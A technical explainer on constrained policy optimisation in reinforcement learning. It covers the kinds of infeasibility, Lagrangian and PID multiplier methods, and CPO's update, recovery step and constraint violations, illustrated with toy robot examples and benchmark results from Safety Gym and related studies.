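# Infeasible policies in constrained policy optimisation: why training stalls outside the safe set, and how trust regions, barriers and projections respond

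## Constrained reinforcement learning and the three meanings of "infeasible"

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and learns by trial and error to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures some harm or expense and must stay below a limit set by the designer. For example, a warehouse robot might earn reward for deliveries and incur cost whenever it drives through an area where people work.

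A freshly initialised neural network acts more or less at random, so its policy may start above the cost limit, and noisy estimates can push a compliant policy over it later. From there, the usual update rule sometimes has no admissible step, or only steps that lower cost slowly and ignore reward. Researchers call this situation "infeasible". They also use the word for a task that no policy could solve within the limit, and for a policy that merely exceeds it. These three problems call for different remedies, and telling them apart requires some formalism.

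### Policies, returns and costs

A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of taking each action a in each state s of the environment. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. J(π) is the expected return when following π. The advantage A(s,a) is the average extra return from taking action a in state s and then following π, compared with following π from s.

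A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function to this set-up. The cost return J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs, computed as J(π) is for rewards, and the problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d. A policy that meets the limit d is feasible. If a policy exceeds the limit, its violation is c = J_C(π) − d. The margin is m = −c = d − J_C(π). A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit, but one is enough for what follows. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) motivates the formulation with an industrial robot arm that learns to assemble a new product. Some of its trial movements could damage the arm or the plant, or hurt people working nearby.

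Subtracting a penalty from the reward can discourage unsafe behaviour, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the right penalty can't be determined from a safety requirement before running the algorithm. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Limiting expected cost instead, however, treats rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike, as Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) observe in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

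In a toy example, a robot runs in episodes of 1,000 steps. At each step it either cuts through a hazard zone (reward 1, cost 1) or goes round it (reward 0.4, cost 0). Its observation is the same at every step, so its policy is a single number p, the probability of taking the shortcut. Without discounting, the expected return is J = 400 + 600p and the expected cost is J_C = 1,000p. Under a cost limit of d = 25, the best policy takes the shortcut on 2.5% of steps and has an expected return of 415.

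### Trust regions, TRPO and PPO

When the policy is a neural network, algorithms cannot solve for the best parameters θ directly, so they improve the policy in steps. Each step uses data that the current policy π_k has just gathered to build a surrogate, which estimates how well another policy would perform. The surrogate averages π_k's advantages over the actions the new policy would take in the states that π_k visited. It has the correct value and slope at π_k but becomes less reliable further away.

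So the algorithm needs a measure of distance between policies, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over actions, this is Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), which is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from π_k, averaged over visited states, is at most a small number δ.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) maximises the surrogate inside that region. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) starts with a scheme that penalises KL divergence and provably never lowers the expected return. The penalty required by the theory was so large that steps became tiny, so TRPO replaces it with a hard bound on the divergence, δ, which was set to 0.01 in the locomotion experiments.

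To compute a step, TRPO replaces the surrogate with a straight line and the KL divergence with a quadratic. Write x for the change in parameters, g for the gradient of expected reward, and H for the Fisher matrix, which is the curvature of the average KL divergence at π_k. The step then solves:

maximise gᵀx subject to ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

The solution is x = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g) · H⁻¹g, a natural-gradient step. It follows the reward gradient after rescaling it with H⁻¹, so that distance is measured by change in the policy's behaviour rather than in its raw parameters. Inverting H is impractical for a large network. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that TRPO instead approximates H⁻¹g with the conjugate gradient method, then shortens the step if a check finds it outside the trust region.

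Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) drops the KL constraint. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), it instead changes the objective to discourage probability ratios π(a|s)/π_k(a|s) far from 1. The common version clips the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so when an action has a positive estimated advantage, raising its ratio above 1 + ε does not increase the objective further. PPO is simpler than TRPO and needs less computation, and many constrained methods build on it.

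### Three things called infeasible

An *infeasible problem* has no solution because every policy has J_C(π) > d. An *infeasible policy* is a current policy π_k with c > 0, whether or not other policies satisfy the constraint. An *infeasible subproblem* is a single update for which no policy inside the trust region meets the approximated constraint.

For the last notion, let b be the gradient of expected cost. The linear estimate of cost after a step x is J_C(π_k) + bᵀx. The step must bring this down to d, which means c + bᵀx ≤ 0, where c = J_C(π_k) − d. By the same calculation that gave the TRPO step, the largest cut in cost that the linear estimate predicts within the trust region is √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b). If c exceeds this number, no step in the trust region meets the requirement.

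For the toy robot, let θ be the log-odds of the shortcut, log(p/(1 − p)). Then b = 1,000p(1 − p) and H = p(1 − p), and with δ = 0.01 the largest predicted cut is 1,000√(0.02p(1 − p)). To get an infeasible problem as well, suppose better sensors show that the detour has an average cost of 0.027 per step. Then J_C = 27 + 973p, and no policy can bring J_C below 27.

| Detour | p | Cost | Violation c | Largest predicted cut | What is infeasible |
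|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.02 | 20 | −5 | 19.8 | Nothing |
| Clean | 0.05 | 50 | 25 | 30.8 | Policy |
| Clean | 0.10 | 100 | 75 | 42.4 | Policy and subproblem |
| Costly | 0.01 | 36.7 | 11.7 | 13.7 | Problem and policy |
| Costly | 0.10 | 124.3 | 99.3 | 41.3 | All three |

Two implications explain the combinations missing from the table. If the problem is infeasible, every policy is, the current one included. And if the subproblem is infeasible, then so is the current policy, because a step of zero always lies inside the trust region and would satisfy the constraint if c were zero or less. (In practice the algorithm sees only an estimate of J_C, so a bad enough batch of data can make a feasible policy look hopeless.)

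In the fourth row, no policy can meet the limit, yet the update finds a step that is predicted to meet it. This happens because the linear estimate is inaccurate. It predicts a cost of 23.0 after the largest step, when the true cost is 29.4. An algorithm in that position can keep taking "admissible" steps without ever reaching the limit. Even when the problem is solvable, an admissible step doesn't guarantee a feasible policy. In the second row, the linear estimate predicts a cost of exactly 25 after the step, but the true cost is about 30, and the algorithm would need another step or two to meet the limit. At p = 0.10 the limit is also attainable in principle, but not in one update, so the algorithm needs another rule for what to do in the meantime.

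A *state* can also be infeasible, meaning that an agent in it can no longer avoid a violation. This is separate from the average cost of a policy. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys the literature on infeasible states.

### Convex in visits, not in parameters

Whether an algorithm can find its way back to the feasible set depends partly on the set's shape, and the shape depends on how one describes a policy. One description is the occupancy measure ρ_π(s,a), the share of time that a policy spends taking action a in state s, with later steps discounted:

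ρ_π(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) π(a|s)

Expected cost is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so it is linear in ρ. For finite state and action sets, the possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides. A cost limit cuts this polytope with a plane, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) uses the part that satisfies the limit as its safe set. This set is convex, so any average of two safe occupancy measures is also safe. For a small, fully known CMDP, a standard linear program finds the optimum.

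Averaging action probabilities gives no such guarantee. Suppose a robot comes to two gates in a row. It passes the first with probability x and, once through, the second with probability y, and it incurs a cost of 1 only if it passes both. Its expected cost is xy, and the limit is 0.25. The policies (x, y) = (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1) both have an expected cost of 0.2. Averaging their action probabilities gives (0.6, 0.6), which has an expected cost of 0.36 and breaks the limit. Averaging their visit frequencies instead gives a robot that passes the first gate 60% of the time and both gates 20% of the time, which is the policy (0.6, 1/3), with an expected cost of 0.2.

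Network weights distort the feasible set further, because they determine action probabilities through many nonlinear layers. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) argue in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* that a policy that reaches the set's curved boundary too early may settle at a point that is safe but yields little reward. A proof that relies on convexity in occupancy space may therefore be little help in predicting the path a network takes during training.

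### Lagrangian methods and the lagging multiplier

The most common way to train under a cost limit avoids infeasible subproblems altogether, because it never imposes the limit on a single step. It folds the violation into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The multiplier λ acts, in the words of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), as a "learned price of constraint violation". The algorithm alternates between two moves. It improves the policy on L with λ fixed, using TRPO or PPO for instance, and then it updates the price:

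λ ← max(0, λ + K_I(J_C(π) − d))

K_I is a learning rate. λ rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The approach is also called primal-dual, because the policy is the "primal" variable and λ is the "dual" one.

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, assume that at least one policy meets the limit with room to spare, which is called the Slater condition. Over the set of all policies, the best value of the constrained problem then equals that of its Lagrangian dual, despite the nonconvexity. The optimal multiplier λ is at most the reward lost by moving from the optimum to the policy with room to spare, divided by that policy's margin. The toy robot with a clean detour can drop the shortcut entirely, which loses 15 points of reward and leaves a margin of 25, so the optimal λ is at most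 0.6. Here it is exactly 0.6, since each extra unit of cost allowed adds 0.6 units of reward. With the costly detour, the Slater condition fails and λ grows without bound, because cost always exceeds the limit by at least 2.

Ding and colleagues also prove convergence for a primal-dual method that takes natural-gradient steps. After T iterations, the average shortfall in reward and the average violation both shrink in proportion to 1/√T. However, the average violation is signed, so a policy with a cost of 0 cancels one with a cost of 50, whichever comes first.

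Violations during training are almost inevitable with the plain update, because λ responds to cost with a delay. Suppose the toy robot starts at p = 0.10 with λ = 0 and K_I = 0.001. Its cost is 100, so λ gains 0.075 per update. If cost stayed at 100, λ would need eight updates to reach 0.6, and until then every policy improvement raises p further. Once λ passes 0.6, cost starts to fall, but λ keeps rising while cost is above the limit of 25. By the time the robot is safe, λ is too high, so cost drops well below the limit. Then λ slowly falls, and the cycle can start again.

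Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this pattern from control engineering. The plain update is an integral controller: it reacts only to the accumulated error. They replaced it with the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule that engineers use for thermostats and motors:

λ = max(0, K_P·c + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

I is the running total of violations, floored at zero, and ∂ is the rise in cost since the last iteration, or zero if cost fell. With K_P = 0.01, the proportional term responds to a violation of 75 by adding 0.75 to the toy robot's multiplier in the same iteration, and this addition shrinks to zero as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is still climbing towards the limit.

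In their experiments on simulated robots, the proportional term damped most of the oscillation. A much larger K_I also removed it, but λ then swung between extremes and final returns dropped. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes multiplier instability as widely recognised. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It includes the plain and PID rules as special cases.

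### Safe exploration and safe convergence

How much the oscillation matters depends on where training happens. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* distinguishes safe exploration, in which every policy during training must meet the limits, from safe convergence, in which only the final policy must. A robot that learns on a factory floor needs safe exploration. Safe convergence may be enough for a policy that is trained in a simulator before it runs on a machine, provided the simulator is accurate.

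Safe convergence and safe exploration call for different measurements. For safe convergence, one compares the final J_C with d. For safe exploration, *Embedding Safety into RL* uses cost regret, the sum of all positive violations over training. Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate, which is total cost divided by total steps, because it counts every unsafe event and not only those above the limit. Suppose the limit is 25 and four successive policies have costs of 50, 0, 50 and 0. Their average cost is 25, so the cost rate is acceptable, but the cost regret is 50. Ray and colleagues concede that two runs can have equal cost rates even if the cost varies widely during one of them.

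### The benchmark tasks

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from two collections of simulated robots. OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in November 2019 with three robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot moves to a series of goals, presses the right buttons, or pushes a box in an arena with hazard zones, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random every episode. Ray and colleagues' experiments cover 18 constrained environments, and by default each step with an unsafe contact or entry into a hazard zone has a cost of 1.

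*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the suite with more robots, camera-based and multi-agent tasks, and velocity tasks that reward a robot for running but assign a cost for speed.

The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. Safety Gym prescribes no threshold, but Ray and colleagues chose d = 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe contact on 2.5% of steps. Ji and colleagues used the same limit, and Stooke and colleagues tried limits from 25 to 200. The limit of 25 applies to the undiscounted sum of costs. A discounted limit of 25 would be far more lenient, because with γ = 0.99 a robot that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever accumulates only 100.

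In Ji and colleagues' single-agent results, unconstrained PPO ended at between 1.3 and 38 times the permitted cost, so the limit does bind. Lagrangian methods reduce this cost but also reduce return. Across Ray and colleagues' 18 environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) cut the final violation to about 3% of unconstrained PPO's but kept only 24% of its return. On the Doggo tasks, the robot was nearly safe but kept essentially none of the return.

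The evidence for PID control is mixed. Ji and colleagues report that PPO with a PID multiplier spent less of its training far above the limit than PPO-Lagrangian did. But in their results table, it exceeded the limit on 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with 6 for PPO-Lagrangian. Damping the oscillations in cost evidently doesn't ensure that the policy settles within the limit.

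## Constrained Policy Optimization: the 2017 update and why it can break the limit

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) is meant to prevent constraint violations, whereas a Lagrangian method reacts to them after they happen. Before each update, CPO estimates the cost of the candidate policies and considers only those whose estimate is within the limit. Achiam and colleagues presented it in 2017 as the first general-purpose method for constrained reinforcement learning that is guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every iteration. How closely it satisfies them depends on how accurate the cost estimates are.

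### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

The data for an update come from the current policy π_k, and as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, they cannot give the exact cost of any other policy π. An exact formula for the difference does exist:

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ), with states and actions both from π

Here A_C(s,a) is the cost advantage, which is π_k's advantage computed for cost instead of reward. To use the formula, one would need to know which states π visits, and nobody has run π yet. CPO's surrogate, like TRPO's, takes the states from π_k instead:

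L_C(π) = E[A_C(s,a)] / (1 − γ), with states from π_k and actions from π

Achiam and colleagues bound the error of this substitution in three moves. Replacing one distribution over states with another changes an average by at most ε times the total difference between the distributions. (ε is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the average cost advantage of π's actions.) That total difference is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two policies' action probabilities. Finally, Pinsker's inequality converts total variation into KL divergence, because the former never exceeds √(KL/2). With D for the average KL divergence between π and π_k, the result is:

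J_C(π) ≤ J_C(π_k) + L_C(π) + [√2·γε/(1 − γ)²]·√D

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) turns a per-step average into a total. The other arises because a small change in behaviour early in a run alters later states.

The same argument gives a lower bound on the new policy's reward. Earlier bounds, including the one behind TRPO, relied on the largest divergence in any single state. The new bound needs only the average divergence over visited states. TRPO limits this average in practice, so the new bound also gave TRPO's trust region a theoretical justification it had lacked.

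### Why the guaranteed update is impractical

With this bound, one can write down an update that never breaks the limit. It maximises the surrogate reward minus a penalty α√D, subject to

J_C(π_k) + L_C(π) + β√D ≤ d, with β = √2·γε/(1 − γ)²

The left side is never below the true cost of π, so any policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. If π = π_k, then L_C and D are both zero, so keeping the current policy is allowed as long as π_k is feasible. A run that starts with a feasible policy therefore stays feasible, and its expected return never falls.

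β is so large that it permits only tiny changes to the policy. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, it is about 1,400. If the current policy has a margin of 5, even a new policy with the same surrogate cost must satisfy √D ≤ 5/1,400, so D can be at most 0.000013, nearly 800 times smaller than the usual 0.01. The permitted change shrinks as the margin does, and a policy exactly at the limit can move only if its surrogate cost falls by more than the penalty.

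Achiam and colleagues replaced the penalties with a hard bound on the divergence, as Schulman and colleagues had done in TRPO. CPO maximises the surrogate reward subject to J_C(π_k) + L_C(π) ≤ d and D ≤ δ. The hard bound allows much larger steps, but the true cost can now exceed the limit d.

### The practical problem and its solution

Even this version is too expensive to solve exactly for a neural network. For small δ, CPO therefore approximates the surrogates with straight lines and the divergence with a quadratic, as TRPO does. With c for the current violation, the problem becomes:

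maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost constraint slices it with a plane. To solve the problem, give each constraint a multiplier: λ is the price of cost, as before, and η is the price of distance. Setting the gradient of the resulting Lagrangian to zero gives

x = (1/η)·H⁻¹(g − λb)

The network may have thousands of parameters, but only λ and η remain unknown. If the plain TRPO step already satisfies the cost constraint, λ is zero and CPO takes that step. Otherwise both constraints normally bind. Write q = gᵀH⁻¹g, r = gᵀH⁻¹b and v = bᵀH⁻¹b. Then:

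λ = (ηc + r)/v and η = √[(q − r²/v) / (2δ − c²/v)]

Substituting these into x splits the step into two parts:

x = −(c/v)·H⁻¹b + (1/η)·H⁻¹(g − (r/v)·b)

The first part of the step moves the estimated cost exactly to the limit. The second part raises reward in a direction that leaves the estimated cost unchanged. The first part uses c²/(2v) of the allowed divergence δ, and the second uses whatever is left. If c is so large that the first part alone would exceed δ, no step within δ can bring the estimated cost to the limit, and CPO switches to a recovery step that only lowers cost.

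At p = 0.02, the toy robot with the clean detour has a cost of 20 and a margin of 5. Its only parameter raises reward and cost together, so the second part is zero and x = 5/19.6 = 0.255, well inside the trust region's limit of 1.01. CPO gets the correct multiplier, λ = 600/1,000 = 0.6, at the first attempt because it calculates λ afresh at each update. The plain Lagrangian method carries λ over from one update to the next, and needed eight updates to reach 0.6 from zero.

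The linear estimate puts the new cost at exactly 25, but the true cost is 25.7. A single update has made a feasible policy infeasible, even with perfect data.

To guard against this, CPO runs a backtracking line search before accepting a step. The search tests the step on the surrogate itself and shortens it until it passes. The toy robot's actions don't affect what it observes, so its surrogate is exact. The test therefore gives the true cost of 25.7, and shortening the step by a fifth lowers the cost to 24.4.

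Implementations loosen the test a little. The OmniSafe library's version of CPO tries up to 20 step lengths and accepts a divergence of up to 1.5 times the target. If the policy is already over the limit, the cost test requires only that the surrogate cost not rise. All this makes CPO more complex to implement than PPO-Lagrangian, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

### How much violation the theory allows

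Suppose an update solves the trust-region problem exactly, before any linearisation. Inserting D ≤ δ into the bound on cost gives the worst case:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the last term allows an excess of 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost per step is at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. At γ = 0.995, the value in Achiam and colleagues' experiments, the allowed excess is about 563 and the largest possible cost is 200. Limiting the worst-case excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 0.0000005, which would make the steps tiny again.

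The excess that the bound permits still goes to zero as δ does, at least as fast as √δ. It is measured from d, not from the previous policy's cost, so errors do not add up from one update to the next. But a designer can't use the bound to set a safety margin in advance, because ε depends on the new policy and is a maximum over all states, including those the robot has never visited. The bound also applies to exact expectations, while CPO in practice works with linearised problems and estimates from samples.

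### Circle and Gather

Because this guarantee is so loose, the case for CPO depends on experiments. Achiam and colleagues used two tasks. In Circle, a robot earns reward for running along a large circle, and each step outside a strip narrower than the circle incurs a cost of 1. No physical walls keep the robot inside the strip. In Gather, each green apple earns a reward of 10 and each red bomb incurs a cost of 1. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid with ten controls.

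| Task | Steps per episode | Cost limit d | Random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | 50–65 | 5 | 5 |
| Ant-Circle | 500 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| Point-Gather | 15 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Ant-Gather | 500 | 0.2 | 10 |

Unconstrained TRPO learned policies that broke the limit, which confirmed that reward and cost were in conflict. CPO approximately met the limit in all five tasks, and in the two Point tasks its cost followed the limit almost exactly.

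Achiam and colleagues mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation (PDO), a Lagrangian method to which they gave the same trust-region step and line search. PDO usually ended with a policy that met the constraint, but it often over- or under-corrected during training. In Ant-Circle, it kept roughly to the limit until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then spiked because running required a higher multiplier, and the multiplier did not rise quickly enough. A very high initial multiplier of 1,000 kept PDO safe in the Point tasks but could substantially reduce its return.

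Achiam and colleagues also trained policies with TRPO and fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of cost. In Ant-Circle, a penalty of 1 produced policies that maximised reward but accumulated enormous costs. With a penalty of 5, the ant avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward. The toy robot shows how behaviour can be this sensitive to the penalty. Its penalised return is 400 + (600 − 1,000λ)p, so it should always take the shortcut if the penalty is below 0.6 and never take it if the penalty is above 0.6. No fixed penalty singles out the policy that takes the shortcut 2.5% of the time, whereas a constraint does so directly.

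### Cost shaping

In four of the five tasks, CPO had some extra help. Achiam and colleagues expected approximation errors to cause violations, so they constrained an inflated cost:

C⁺ = C + Δ

Here Δ is the predicted probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 in Point-Circle, 20 in the ant and humanoid tasks). A small neural network, trained alongside the policy, makes this prediction. Because C⁺ is never below C, keeping C⁺ within the limit leaves some room for error. Δ also rises as the robot approaches a hazard, which gives the learner more warning than a cost that appears only on contact.

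Point-Gather's episodes were too short for cost shaping to be useful. In Ant-Gather, Achiam and colleagues scaled Δ down by a factor of 100.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested cost shaping by training CPO with and without it in Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather and measuring the true cost C. Shaping compensated for almost all of CPO's approximation error, although CPO nearly satisfied the constraint without it. In the comparison with PDO, the cost curves show the shaped cost C⁺ in every environment except Point-Gather, so a curve at the limit represents a policy whose true cost is lower.

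### A harder benchmark

CPO's advantage over Lagrangian methods did not carry over to Safety Gym. Averaged over the 18 constrained environments, CPO's final violation was 59% of unconstrained PPO's, compared with 2% for TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. CPO kept far more of the return (78% against 33%), but that does not make up for breaking the limit. On the Doggo tasks, CPO's violation was slightly worse than unconstrained PPO's.

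Those runs omitted cost shaping, so they test a weaker version of CPO, which might have done better with it. The 2017 ablation suggested that CPO could almost do without shaping, but in Safety Gym it clearly could not.

In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) wrote that Safety Gym "allows us to find the limits of CPO". He kept the original results but called the comparison with PDO "complicated". His later work turned to PID control of the multiplier.

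### Where the violations come from

CPO's cost estimate can go wrong at several points, and the worst-case bound covers only one of them, the shift in visited states. This shift occurs in the example of the robot with two gates, which it passes with probabilities x and y. Its cost is xy, and its limit is 0.25. Suppose an update raises both probabilities from 0.45 to 0.502, a change small enough to fit inside a trust region with δ = 0.01. The surrogate adds the effects of the two changes separately and predicts a cost of 0.249, but the true cost is 0.252. It omits the combined effect of reaching the second gate more often and being more likely to pass through it once there. A line search on the surrogate cannot catch this error, because the surrogate's predicted cost is below the limit.

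Linearisation adds its own error, which took the toy robot from a cost of 20 to 25.7. According to the analysis in *CSPO* (2026), a later method for constrained policies, this error grows with the square of the step, while the intended change in cost grows in proportion to the step. Halving the toy robot's step cuts the error from 0.66 to 0.16. This scaling is the main reason for keeping δ small, and the line search can catch much of the remaining error.

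Sampling noise can also break the limit, because CPO estimates J_C, g and b from a batch of runs. In Humanoid-Circle, a batch of 50,000 steps held 50 full episodes. If the toy robot has a true cost of 26, its average cost over 50 episodes will be 25 or less about 8% of the time, and the algorithm will then treat an infeasible policy as feasible. Real robots are likely to have noisier costs, because a robot that enters a hazard tends to stay there for a while. Noise also matters more here than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the best policy usually sits right at the limit, where even an error that is zero on average puts the true cost above the limit about half the time.

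The cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from the current state, can reduce this noise but adds its own errors, so estimating A_C involves choosing how much to rely on the critic and how much on the costs the robot later incurred. Achiam and colleagues found that relying fully on the observed costs led to large overestimates of the size of b for the more complex robots, and that CPO then took unsafe steps. Noise may be the cause, since random errors tend to lengthen an estimated vector. Overestimating b makes a small step back towards the limit look sufficient when it isn't. Giving the critic more weight fixed the problem.

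### Is estimation error the main cause?

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Finite-Horizon Gradient-based Estimation* that CPO and related methods estimate the wrong quantity. Benchmarks such as Safety Gym limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode of fixed length, but the surrogate L_C assumes an infinite horizon with discounted costs. Setting γ = 1 would remove the discount, but it would also make the surrogate's formula divide by zero.

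To see how much this matters, they built a very simple task in which an agent moves along a line for 100 steps and its cost at each step depends on its position. They then compared the change in cost that the surrogate predicted with the actual change. The error was sometimes larger than the actual change. In those cases, it would have been more accurate to assume that the update had no effect on cost.

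Their alternative, Constrained Gradient-based Policy Optimization (CGPO), requires a differentiable simulator, in which one can calculate how a small change in an action alters everything that follows. The algorithm divides each episode into short windows, 10 steps long in the experiments. It traces reward and cost back through each window and uses critics to estimate what comes after it, which gives g and b for the undiscounted sums. It then solves the same kind of problem as CPO, but with ordinary distance between parameters instead of KL divergence. It also shrinks the trust region when its prediction errors become large relative to the remaining margin.

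Dai and colleagues tested CGPO on four simulated control tasks with five seeds each. The table shows what percentage of the updates made near the limit broke it. SHAC-Lag is a Lagrangian method that also gets its gradients from the differentiable simulator.

| Method | CartPole | Reacher | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDO | 12.0 | 64.4 | 74.6 | 51.8 |
| SHAC-Lag | 46.3 | 50.6 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
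| CPO | 6.0 | 30.7 | no result | 24.6 |
| CGPO | 4.0 | 14.3 | 7.3 | 6.4 |

CPO has no result on HalfCheetah because it never found a good feasible policy there. On the other three tasks, CPO broke the limit about 1.5 to almost 4 times as often as CGPO. The SHAC-Lag control shows that accurate gradients are not enough by themselves, but they help when the algorithm also imposes the limit on each update. Imposing the limit also seems not to be enough without accurate gradients, since CGPO's training became slow and unstable when Dai and colleagues gave it gradients estimated from samples.

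This is good evidence that estimation error is a main cause of CPO's violations, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. CGPO also has better reward gradients and an adaptive trust region, either of which could account for part of the gap. Even with accurate estimates, CGPO still broke the limit in up to 14% of updates near it, so a good deal of the problem remains unexplained.

Dai and colleagues' table counts how often a policy is over the limit, while the Safety Gym figures measure how far over it is at the end of training. A Lagrangian method that hovers around the limit will do badly on the first measure and well on the second. This is why the table seems to contradict Safety Gym, where Lagrangian methods came much closer to the limit than CPO did. Lagrangian methods also adjust their multiplier using observed costs, whereas nothing in CPO's update corrects its predictions if they are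 consistently too low.

CGPO relies on gradients from the simulator, and these are unreliable in the many tasks that involve contacts and collisions. Its estimates were worse on HalfCheetah than on the simple line task. Dai and colleagues also had some success with gradients from a learned model of the environment, though this took more computation.

### Starting outside the limit

Better estimates do not help a policy that starts out unsafe. The guaranteed update keeps every policy feasible only if the first one is, and a randomly initialised network may not be. Achiam and colleagues discuss infeasible policies mainly as the result of an occasional bad step. The toy robot at p = 0.10, for example, has no admissible step, even with perfect knowledge of b. The worst-case bound doesn't apply to it because the bound assumes that the update had a solution.

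## How training stalls when no admissible step exists

When a policy is over the limit, CPO first checks whether a single update can bring it back. It compares the violation with the largest cut in cost that the linear estimate predicts within the trust region. The subproblem is infeasible exactly when

c > √(2δ · bᵀH⁻¹b)

If a safe policy's margin is larger than the right-hand side, no step in the trust region can reach the limit, so CPO takes a plain TRPO step without considering cost.

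Achiam and colleagues derive these cases in an appendix, which defines the trust region as xᵀHx ≤ δ, without the main text's factor of ½. A program that combines the appendix's formulas with the main text's δ makes the trust region's radius too small by a factor of √2, so it finds more subproblems infeasible than it should.

### CPO's recovery step

If the test fails, CPO gives up on reward for one update and lowers the estimated cost as far as the trust region permits:

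x = −√(2δ/v)·H⁻¹b, with v = bᵀH⁻¹b

The normal update approaches the recovery step as c rises, because reducing the cost takes up more of δ, until at the threshold nothing is left for reward. Achiam and colleagues call the recovery step principled for this reason. The argument works well for a policy just past the threshold. It is less clear why reward should be left out of every update when the policy is far past the threshold and needs hundreds of updates to get back.

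CGPO, the method that gets its gradients from a differentiable simulator, has the same weakness. Dai and colleagues use an equivalent test and fallback.

A line search follows the recovery step, as it does the normal one. Read literally, CPO's pseudocode has a problem here: its line search enforces the estimated constraints, and in a recovery update there may be no step that meets them. This is why implementations such as OmniSafe (2023) require only that the surrogate cost not rise. (OmniSafe's allowance of 1.5 times the target divergence comes from its documentation; its source code allows no excess.)

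### A running example

A two-parameter example shows how recovery works and how it stalls. Let H be the identity matrix, so the distance between policies is the ordinary distance between their parameters, and let δ = 0.02, which gives the trust region a radius of √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. The cost gradient is b = (1, 0), the reward gradient is g = (0.6, 0.8), and the policy starts out violating the constraint by c = 0.3. Increasing the first parameter raises both reward and cost, while increasing the second raises only reward. For simplicity, the gradients stay the same as the policy moves.

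The largest possible cut in cost is 0.2, which is less than 0.3, so the first update must be pure recovery.

| Update | Violation before | Step | Violation after | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (recovery) | 0.3 | (−0.2, 0) | 0.1 | −0.12 |
| 2 (normal) | 0.1 | (−0.1, 0.173) | 0 | +0.08 |
| 3 (normal) | 0 | (0, 0.2) | 0 | +0.16 |

The second update needs only half the radius to correct the cost violation and uses the rest to change the second parameter. After three updates, the policy meets the limit and earns more reward than it did at the start. CPO works as intended here, and the single recovery step does little harm.

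If the cost gradient shrinks to b = (0.01, 0) and everything else stays the same, each recovery step still moves the policy by 0.2 but lowers cost by only 0.002, so the policy needs 150 updates to reach the limit. Each update also reduces reward by 0.12, for a total loss of 18. At 50,000 environment steps per update, the batch size in Achiam and colleagues' Humanoid-Circle task, the robot would spend 7.5 million steps over the limit.

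In general, the number of updates is about c/√(2δv). Measuring cost in different units doesn't change this number, because c and √v change by the same factor. A larger trust region would reduce it in principle, but finishing in one update would require δ = 450, and the gradients wouldn't be reliable anywhere near that far away.

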